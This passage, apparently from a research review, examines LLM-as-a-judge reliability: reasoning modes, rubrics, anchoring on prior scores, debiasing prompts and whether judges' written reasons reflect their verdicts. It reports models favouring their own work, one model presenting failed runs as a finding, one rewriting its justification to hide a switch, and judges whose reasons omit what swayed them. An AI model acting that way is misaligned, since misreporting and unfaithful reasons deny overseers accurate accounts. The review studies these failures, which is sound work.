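Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen 3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and programming. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the judge less accurate.

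They then looked at individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. When the better answer was obvious or the question was one of factual recall, the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning. Reasoning did harm when the judge widened the question to include irrelevant considerations, much as people do in the dilution effect. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

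Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that reasoning makes some verdicts worse. They trained a program to decide, from the text of each comparison, whether the judge should reason about it. On data like the program's training data, a judge guided by it was at least as accurate as one that always reasoned, and often more accurate, with roughly half the computation. It could only be more accurate if the program switched reasoning off on pairs where the direct verdict was better. Chance errors could not be predicted from the text, so the harm from reasoning is not all due to chance.

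Cost is another reason for developers to use reasoning selectively. In the datasets Zhang and colleagues used for a separate test, reasoning multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 to 11.2.

They also found that choosing between the modes helped less as the models grew, because the larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model is still much weaker than the best available models, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in those.

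### Rubrics against free reasoning

Developers can also help a judge by telling it what to look for. With thinking turned off, Jayarao and colleagues tried giving the judge a rubric (a short written list of criteria), a good answer to the same question written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a set of example pairs with the correct verdicts. The table shows the 4B model's results and the amount of computation each aid used relative to the plain prompt.

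| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2–9.0 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5 |

Thinking came first in three categories. On Safety it came behind all three aids, and the rubric beat it by almost eight points.

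The safety rubrics described what a correct refusal contains, and penalised answers that hedged, amplified harmful content or refused a harmless request. Much of this is policy set by the people who run the system, such as whether a refusal should include an explanation, and a judge can't work out their decision by thinking harder. A rubric adds little when judging a mathematical proof, because everyone agrees on what counts as correct and the difficulty lies in checking the proof.

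The overlap between the two modes supports this reading. On Safety, the 4B judge was right in at least one mode on 90.4 per cent of the items. Even choosing the better mode for every item would therefore have scored five points less than using the rubric without thinking. The rubric must have supplied something that the judge lacked in both modes.

Two things make the rubric's success less impressive. First, the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so the judge received advice suited to each kind of question. A judge of miscellaneous requests would not have such tailored advice. Second, the benefit depended on the model. The rubric raised the 1.7B model's safety score from 71.6 to 84.5 per cent but lowered the smallest model's from 47.8 to 44.0, although the researchers describe the benefit as consistent across sizes. The smallest model may have been unable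 to follow the longer instructions.

Jayarao and colleagues report no results for thinking and a rubric together, though most developers would want to use both. If the rubric provides the standard and the model uses thinking to check answers against it, the two should help in different ways, and the combination should do best on questions that need both.

The order in which a rubric describes its scores can also affect judgments when it shouldn't. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score single answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24 per cent of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46 per cent of Qwen3-8B's, mostly by one point. The prompt told the judges to write detailed feedback before scoring, so giving reasons first was not enough to make the scores stable. The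 feedback might still have helped, because the study did not test the judges without it.

A score can change and become more accurate. Adding a reference answer, marked as deserving a 5, changed 46 per cent of GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark, almost twice as many as reversing the rubric did. But Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that reference answers make scores more accurate, and Jayarao's 4B judge gained ten points on Chat Hard when given one. Measuring only consistency would therefore class one of the more useful aids among the worst disturbances.

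### Drawings, stories and other matters of taste

RewardBench provides little evidence about taste, because many of its labels rest on one answer being correct or following a policy, whereas the students in the jam study were judging something with no correct answer. The nearest equivalent for models is *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), in which three models rated the creativity of people's drawings and AI-generated images, with reasoning on and off. The study scored the models by their agreement with human ratings, much as Wilson and Schooler compared students' ratings with those of expert tasters.

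Reasoning made almost no difference. The largest gain in the six comparisons was .012, for Kimi K2.5 on the drawings. Qwen 3.6 Plus lost .075 on the AI-generated images. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of the jam study, where each student ranked only five jams. But agreement in the jam study collapsed after students analyzed their reasons, and nothing similar happened in the picture study.

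Ratings predicted from the wording of the models' reasoning alone correlated .53 with human ratings of the AI-generated images and .40 with those of the drawings. So the reasoning included qualities that people care about, but this didn't improve the ratings. Perhaps these qualities already influenced the models' direct ratings. In that case reasoning would neither help nor harm, because reweighting changes a judgment only when the reasons emphasise different qualities from those that shaped the first reaction. The loss for Qwen 3.6 Plus might be a mild case of reweighting, or chance.

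Reasoning doesn't seem to help model judges of creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested model judges on pairs of texts that people had compared by taste. On average, the judges agreed with the human preference 53.9 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50. Models with a reasoning mechanism did no better than the others (r = .08). On the English texts, Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0 per cent, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7.

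This is weaker evidence than the picture study because it compares different models, and Doubao may be a better judge of prose for reasons unrelated to thinking. A benefit from any method is also hard to detect when judges are nearly guessing. Specialised reward models, which developers train to score answers, did better than the general-purpose judges, so the texts did differ in ways a model could detect. Some of these reward models also reason before scoring. Reasoning about style may help only models that have learned what readers like.

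Model judges can also have strong preferences that readers don't share. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones, but did not vary whether the judges reasoned. A panel of model judges gave the reasoning model's story the higher score in 59 of 60 pairs. Human readers, who voted on separate qualities of the stories, favoured the reasoning model in only 58 per cent of their votes.

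Some of this contrast could arise without bias. If 58 per cent of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always reported the majority view would choose it 60 times out of 60. But the judges also scored the stories by GPT-5, a reasoning model, about 1.1 standard deviations higher, a large gap given how divided readers were. The researchers found that this preference was partly associated with surface style. The same judging method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so a judge that matches human ratings in one test may stop agreeing with them when the writers improve.

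### Judges of their own work

Model judges may also favour their own output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

The named-author test could not have detected this, because it measures whether the label "Qwen3" sways a Qwen judge, whichever model wrote the answer. A model comparing its own report with another model's may rate its own higher without recognising it.

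*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) sets out several possible explanations for why a model prefers its own work. The work may really be better, which would make the preference correct. It may also seem more familiar to the model. Or the same preference for a certain style may shape both how the model writes and how it judges, in which case it would rate that style just as highly in someone else's work.

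Epoch's result counts against the first explanation, if its staff were right about which work was better. The story experiment gives some reason to doubt the second. The reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, than the other stories were, but the judges still preferred them. The judges were not assessing their own stories, though, so familiarity could still matter when a model judges its own work.

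The third explanation fits some mistakes from an earlier round of the same tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of Epoch's charts, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token limit, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A model that doesn't treat clutter as a fault will draw cluttered charts and approve of them, and one that mistakes a set-up error for a discovery will probably make the same mistake when it grades the report.

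If that is the cause, more reasoning would not help much, because the judge would reason from the same standards it used to produce the work. A more capable judge apparently would not help either. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Epoch's finding doesn't show what reasoning contributes, because it includes no comparison with reasoning turned off. To separate the possible explanations, researchers could have a model judge three pieces of work on the same task: its own, another model's with the same faults, and a better one by a person. If the model rates the first two equally, it favors the style. If it prefers only its own, something about its own writing must matter, and the researchers could then turn reasoning on and off to see whether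 the preference changes.

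## Model judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use a model judge to score successive versions of the same work. A model writes a summary, the judge scores it, the model revises it, and the judge scores the new version. If the prompt includes the earlier rounds, the judge sees the old score before it gives a new one. People's estimates move towards numbers they have just seen, so a judge's new score might move towards the old one.

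Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on eight models. The judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance threshold. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, had written five texts each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual answers, all meant to be "competent but not exceptional".

Each judge scored every text, unchanged, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it added the attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They kept it below 4 because a text that had already passed would not normally be resubmitted.

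The effect is the judge's mean score in the third condition minus its mean score in the first. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The effect is 4.36 − 5.00 = −0.64. Calling the text a revision accounts for −0.20. The other −0.44 comes from the attempt number and the earlier score together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers chose this text for a closer look because its effect was large, so it isn't typical.

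### How far the scores fell

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
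| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of texts would easily explain, though two of those seven falls were tiny. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 22 fewer of every hundred texts when the prompt for the same texts included the full history (the revision label, the attempt number and the earlier score). Model size doesn't predict the result, since the smallest Llama's scores moved much more than those of the two larger ones. DeepSeek-R1's scores fell by about a quarter of a point even though it reasons at length before it answers. All eight models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

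The average fall was 0.05 on code review, 0.28 on creative writing, 0.32 on summarization and 0.34 on factual answers. The earlier score did not consistently matter less where the judge could check the work for itself. A judge can check both code and factual answers, but code review had the smallest fall and factual answers had the largest.

Some of these texts already scored close to 5, which left little room for a rise. That explains at most part of the drop, because scores also fell in 50 of the 60 pairings of judge and text where the usual score was between 3.0 and 4.5.

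### Anchoring, or taking a hint

Every earlier score in this study was below the pass mark, so the results could reflect a pull towards the earlier score or a general habit of marking down anything that has failed before. On the creative-writing text, the first digit of GPT-4.1's score went from a probable 5 to an almost certain 4, with practically no difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. This looks more like marking down a failure. On a summarization text, though, GPT-4.1's new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one, or almost 0.8 between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9.

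It is also debatable whether the judges made a mistake. Nobody told them that the earlier score was random, and a human examiner who learned that a colleague had given an essay 1.5 might sensibly look harder for faults. But developers usually want the second score to be an independent check, which it isn't if it partly repeats the first.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a design that could help settle this. Models making factual estimates see the same number, described either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A judge that only weighs evidence should ignore the number when it is described as random.

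### Reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summarization text just mentioned, with GPT-4.1 as the only judge. In one, they asked for a chain of thought that analysed each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. In the other, they warned the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision history.

| Added instruction | Mean score, no history | Mean score, earlier score shown | Effect | Tokens per call |
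|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 515 |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 606 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 546 |

Neither remedy reduced the effect. With a chain of thought, the judge gave a higher score when it saw no history but almost the same score as before when it saw one, so the gap grew by nearly half. The warning raised the score by about the same amount with or without a history, so it seems to have made the judge more generous without reducing the history's influence. That increase could easily be mistaken for a success, because it moved the score of a text with a history from 3.82 to 4.04, just over the pass mark.

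With the chain-of-thought instruction, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.51, almost twice as much as with no instruction. Similarly, the students who expected an interview made more use of irrelevant facts about Robert. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on how high the earlier one was, but it was still lower than when the judge saw no earlier score.

This test is very narrow. Its 1,500 calls show precisely how GPT-4.1 treats one text, but they provide little evidence about other texts or judges. The chain of thought was also short, adding only about 50 tokens to the response. The required output format listed the score before the rationale, so some of the analysis may have come too late to affect the score. A judge with a proper thinking mode might do better, although DeepSeek-R1's results in the main experiment are not encouraging.

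The warning did better on a second task, which had right answers. The researchers took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted them into three classes, and an older model had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 then classified them again, either with no history or with a wrong label from a supposed earlier attempt. For messages that the older model had got wrong, this was its actual label. For the rest, the researchers picked a wrong one. They report the two groups separately, and adding them together gives these totals:

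| Added instruction | Correct, no earlier label | Correct, wrong label shown | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 39.7% | 9.1 |
| Chain of thought | 52.4% | 42.4% | 10.0 |
| Warning | 51.9% | 48.3% | 3.6 |

The chain of thought made GPT-4.1 somewhat more accurate but no better at resisting the wrong label. The warning removed more than half of the loss overall, and all of it among messages that the older model had got right. Among messages that the older model had got wrong, the judge still corrected fewer mistakes when it saw the old label (22.5 per cent) than when it didn't (29.7 per cent). The study doesn't explain why the same warning worked here but failed on the summarization text, so a developer would have to test it on each task.

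### Arguing against a first impression

Warnings don't eliminate anchoring in people either, but asking people why the number might be wrong can help. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not try this, and nobody seems to have tested it on a model judge that has seen an earlier score. The closest experiment on model judges is about overconfidence.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models each attempted 100 programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The standard prompt was to review the solution and give an estimate. The other prompt included the line "Your job is to find problems" and an instruction to look actively for flaws before estimating.

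| Reviewer | Solutions that worked | Average estimate, standard prompt | Fall in estimate when looking for flaws: working solutions | The same: failed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 8 points | 16 points |

One case shows how the instruction can help. A solution that failed had added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue's code. The standard reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of being right. The reviewer looking for flaws found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the solution a 25 per cent chance.

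Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that remedies for overconfidence in people merely hint at which way to move the answer. The last two columns test that suspicion. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it got no better at telling them apart, and a simple statistical correction of its original estimates would have worked better. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for solutions that failed, which suggests that they had found real faults, but with only 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant (p = .18 for Gemini and .09 for Claude). Looking for flaws also raised the cost of a review from 23 cents to 52.

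### Models making estimates

Other experiments ask models for their own estimates instead of judgments of someone's work. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters usually became 10 or 11 percentage points more confident of winning during the debate. When the prompt also told them to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win", their confidence rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. That is still too high, since two opponents can't both have a 70 per cent chance of winning.

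The results are weaker for anchors, and most of the instructions researchers have tried don't ask the model to argue against the number. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that neither a chain of thought nor an instruction to ignore the number fully removed its influence on GPT-4 and Gemini. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. Their best prompt told the model to set itself a standard for rethinking the question before it answered. This cut the share of such questions that showed clear anchoring from 38 to 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 43 to 35 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. But when the number was unrelated to the question, the same prompt raised Qwen's share from 35 to 50 per cent.

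In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, anchoring was the only one of six biases that clearly ran in the same direction as in people, and longer thinking didn't reduce it. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five test items, but only by about a tenth on average, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

Considering the opposite might also work simply by raising the thought that other answers are possible, as Hirt and Markman believed. Jhang asked models for five candidate answers instead of one, which should encourage that thought, but found no consistent improvement. Asking the models to weight each candidate made their answers to probability problems worse by 2.75 percentage points on average.

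Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, had more success with stereotypes. One of their methods makes a model imagine a person who defies the stereotype and then revise its answer. Four other methods, such as taking the person's perspective, reduced bias by similar amounts, so the benefit may come more from guided revision than from imagining the opposite. In *CogBias* (2026), general instructions to avoid bias made three models more accurate on problems about framing but less accurate on several others, including the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the judgment of the rest.

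The wording of a request to reconsider matters too. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT that question after it had sorted words about home and work between "Sara" and "John", and it pointed out the stereotypes in its answer. Hills gives examples like this one but doesn't measure whether the second answers were better. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) found that a similar question can make things worse. When a single follow-up questioned Claude Haiku 4.5's recommended price and repeated a price someone else had suggested, the model often switched to that price and rewrote its justification as if it had reached the new figure independently. GPT-5.4 Mini switched less readily. Asking a judge whether it is sure while reminding it of the earlier score could likewise strengthen that score's influence.

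### An experiment on judges

A proper test would use texts that human experts have already scored. Each judge would see either no earlier score or one that is well below, equal to, or well above the experts' score. The judge would then score the text immediately, after a general analysis, or after giving two reasons why the earlier score might be wrong. The general analysis should be about as long as the reasons, so that extra writing can't explain any difference between their results.

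If arguing works, the judge's new scores should depend less on whether the earlier score was low or high, and they should be closer to the experts' scores. The texts with a correct earlier score would show whether arguing leads the judge to replace it with a wrong one.

One more group should argue for a higher score whatever the earlier score was. In the experiment on German election forecasts, arguments moved people's estimates without reliably shrinking the anchor's influence. If the same happens here, all the new scores will rise but the gap between them will remain. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), a study of models that review research papers with a suggested score in the prompt, counts how many of a human reviewer's points also appear in the model's review. The same measure could show whether an earlier score changes which points a judge raises as well as the score it gives.

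### Taking the score out

A judge that tries to reason its way past an earlier score has to work out how far the score has moved it and correct by exactly that much. If the developer deletes the score and runs the judge afresh, no correction is needed, because a model computes its answer from the text in its prompt. Deleting the score also shortens the prompt, whereas the chain of thought and the warning raised the number of tokens by 18 and 6 per cent respectively.

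Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested how well ignoring information substitutes for not having it. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. They then measured how much including these details changed the log odds of a "yes". An increase of 3.85, for instance, raises a 50 per cent chance to 98 per cent.

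| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its blind answer (log odds) |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy below the original, and an instruction to consider only the copy | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced average favouritism between groups, but moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information. The last row matters most for judges, because a clean copy of the text doesn't help much if the original is still earlier in the conversation.

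Christian and Mazor then let the models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. When a model saw the copy's answer, it usually adopted it, and its answers came closer to the blind ones than with any instruction alone. But the models didn't use this option reliably on their own. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only about a quarter to a third of cases when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, and it sometimes left in a pronoun that revealed the gender. It is safer for the surrounding program to remove the information and record the blind verdict directly.

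A judge's own earlier verdict can influence it as much as someone else's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to choose again, usually with advice from a supposed second model. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5 per cent when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". Seeing the first choice therefore made the model less likely to change its answer, though more changes don't necessarily mean better answers. The same effect may weaken the method in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which has a judge reconsider its verdict after reading an analysis of its likely biases, because the prompt includes the original verdict. It would be easy to test whether the method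 works better with that verdict removed.

Nobody could run Kumaran's experiment on people, because they would remember their first choice. A university can hide a colleague's mark from an examiner, but once she has seen it, the university has to ask another examiner for an independent mark. A developer can instead run the same model judge again without showing it the earlier score.

A developer who removes the earlier score also has to remove wording that hints at it. The word "revision" alone lowered GPT-4.1's score for the creative-writing text, and a leftover comment such as "still too vague" would reveal much of what the old score did. Removal also discards whatever the earlier judge got right. If the old score is for the same text and is informative, the developer can collect a blind score first and combine the two outside the model. For example, a blind score of 4.2 and an earlier score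 of 3.0 average to 3.9 when the blind score gets three times as much weight. The developer can then adjust that weight against human marks, which isn't possible when the judge has mixed the two scores in an unknown proportion.

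## Whether a model's written reasons determine its score

The reasons a model judge writes before its score can change the score, but they don't necessarily do so. If they don't, they can't make the judgment better or worse, and the human findings about giving reasons would not carry over to model judges.

Suppose a model judge writes that the third step of a proof divides by zero, and gives the proof 2 out of 10. The model may have found the error by writing through the steps, in which case its reasons produced the score. It may instead have been likely to give a low score from the start, perhaps because the proof was untidy, and have written the reason as a justification. Or an early leaning toward a low score may have influenced the written reasons, which then lowered the score further. Changing the written reasons should affect the score differently in each case.

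| Change to the reasons | If they produce the score | If they rationalise it | If both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit out the fault | Score rises | Score stays at 2 | Score rises partway |
| Cut them short before the fault | Score rises | Score stays at 2 | Score rises partway |
| Replace them with praise | Score becomes high | Score stays at 2 | Score rises, most where the early leaning was weak |

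Even if the score depends on the reasons, they may not explain it fully. A judge might call an answer "thorough" because it is long, then give it a high score because of that word. Deleting the word would lower the score, but length appears nowhere in the reasons. Researchers therefore need a second kind of test to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which a model's written reasons reflect what determined its answer. In this test, they change a suspected cause, such as length, and check whether it appears in the reasons.

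### Replacing the reasoning

The most drastic replacements come from work on problem-solving. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted a passage into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. Some passages were about an unrelated question, some were about a slightly altered one, and some reached a wrong answer to the original question. They tested five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and programming.

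Without an added passage, every model answered more than 70 per cent of the questions correctly. Every type of passage lowered accuracy. In the worst case, a model lost 92 per cent of its original accuracy, which would reduce a score of 80 per cent to about 6 per cent. Yet when the researchers asked whether an unrelated passage was helpful, the large models almost always identified it as unhelpful.

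The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures after short unrelated passages were inserted. In 28, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. In 29, it rechecked its work at least once, but while still working on the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage contained a wrong solution or a complete answer to the altered question, but the models still reached no more than about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

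These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's answer is always settled before its chain of thought and unaffected by it. But they show only that text inserted from elsewhere can override the model's answer, not that the model's own text normally determines it. A student asked to continue someone else's solution to a different problem may well fail, even if she could have answered her own question without writing anything.

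Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, gave five small models questions about social groups. One question asked who blew up a restaurant, after a story that named two customers of different races but didn't say who did it. A larger model then marked each of the chains of thought the models wrote as biased or unbiased. Biased thoughts tended to go with biased answers, but the correlation was below .6 in every category.

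A correlation of that size allows many exceptions. For example, if 30 thoughts and 30 answers are biased across 100 questions, and 20 questions have both, the correlation is .52, but a third of the biased answers follow a thought with no visible bias. The true link may also be stronger than measured, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes.

They then put thoughts into the prompt. Biased thoughts made the answers less fair, while unbiased ones generally made them fairer, though less so if another model had written them. So the thoughts could influence the answers without fully accounting for them, as we would expect if both processes occur. Some of the influence may be copying, since a thought often states which answer it favours.

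Judges also respond to reasons that someone else has written. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can process both images and text on wrong answers with and without an explanation. Plausible explanations reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected by 12 to 14 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive ones worked no better than plain ones. Judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10 per cent when the explanation was empty.

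### Causes that the reasons leave out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges mention what sways them. Six judges compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, 100 pairs of each. The researchers attached invented labels, such as a date of 1950 on one text and 2025 on the other, then swapped the labels. If a judge chose the first text 65 times when it had the newer date and 35 times when it had the older one, the shift was 30 points.

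| Label | Texts | Judge | Shift in choices (points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Date | Factual answers | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
| Date | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Author's education | Stories | Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | Qwen3 235B | −3 | 46% |

Anyone looking for bias in these judges' reasons would miss some real biases and suspect others that barely affected the verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku very strongly preferred newer stories, but its reasons never mentioned dates. Qwen3 often mentioned ethnicity, which hardly affected its choices. Averaged over all the labels, the judges were swayed more on stories than on factual answers (23 points against 18) but mentioned the labels less often (2 per cent of the time against 10). Verdicts on stories are also the hardest for a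 reader to check independently.

The judges had to choose before giving a reason, so their reasons could not have influenced their choices. The same was true of the shoppers who explained why they preferred a jam they had rejected, and of the passers-by in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, who never mentioned the stockings' position. Reasons written before the verdict might reveal more about how the judge reached it, since the judge would be using them.

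### Score first or explanation first

If a judge's reasons help to produce its score, writing them afterwards should change the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that wrote a critique before their verdict, after it, or not at all. The judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item on a rubric. Their verdicts served as rewards for training small models, which a stronger model then tested.

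The order mattered most for the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the test scores, out of 1, of one model trained on that judge's verdicts.

| Judge's output | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | .140 | .266 | .371 | .302 |
| Verdict only | .149 | .257 | .398 | .340 |
| Verdict, then critique | .153 | .275 | .414 | .346 |

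On three of the four tests, the model did worst when its judge had written the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which then lead it to the wrong verdict. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding that inserted mistakes are hard to recover from. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the same model's scores never differed by more than .017. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it writes its output, so it may have reasoned first even when asked for the verdict first.

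The small differences between the second and third rows of the table must come from the instruction to write a critique, or from chance, because the critique came after the score and could not have affected it.

Training results are an indirect measure of judgment, so the researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate method in five of eight settings. Judges were more lenient when they gave the verdict first than when they wrote the critique first, passing more of the answers that met a criterion but also more of those that didn't.

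Another model checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it, probably because it is easier to argue for a conclusion that has already been written. A close match between a judge's reasons and its score is therefore poor evidence that the reasons produced the score.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed more with people when it gave its score before the explanation. This also reduced the tokens needed per judgment from about 150 to 10, because the researchers needed only the score. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker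 judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a chain of thought narrowed the spread of possible scores and often made judges less accurate, which suggests one way that reasoning can hurt. A judge that answers directly might give a 60 per cent probability to a score of 4 and 40 per cent to a score of 3. A developer who can see these probabilities can record the average, 3.6, and rank the answer below one that is a clear 4. If the judge first writes a chain of thought favouring a 4, it puts nearly all the probability on 4, and the two answers tie.

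None of this contradicts the large gains that Jayarao and colleagues found from a trained thinking mode, mostly on questions with steps to check. A judge without that training has less chance to discover anything by writing a short critique on a question that involves no calculation.

### Collecting the evidence first

A judge can also write its evidence in one step and its scores in another. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judges write notes with quotations on each criterion, then score two summaries using only those notes. They compared this with asking the judges directly for a verdict. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was better, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program.

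After the judges had seen the wrong labels and given their verdicts, the researchers revealed the right labels. Judges that had answered directly changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts, while those that had first written notes changed 5 to 22 per cent. The judges that wrote notes also correctly called most pairs a tie. That doesn't fully explain why they changed so few verdicts, because judges that received a list of criteria but wrote no separate notes did the same and still changed about four verdicts in five.

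The notes may have helped by giving the judge something other than the labels to score from. But the prompt also forbade new evidence, so the judges may have kept their verdicts partly because of that rule. It is also unclear how much the labels influenced the judges. Correct labels moved the direct judges in the expected direction, but swapped labels barely moved them the other way, which is odd if they were following the labels.

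### Deciding before writing

A judge could settle on a verdict before writing any reasons and then argue for it. Researchers look for such early decisions with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model as it runs.

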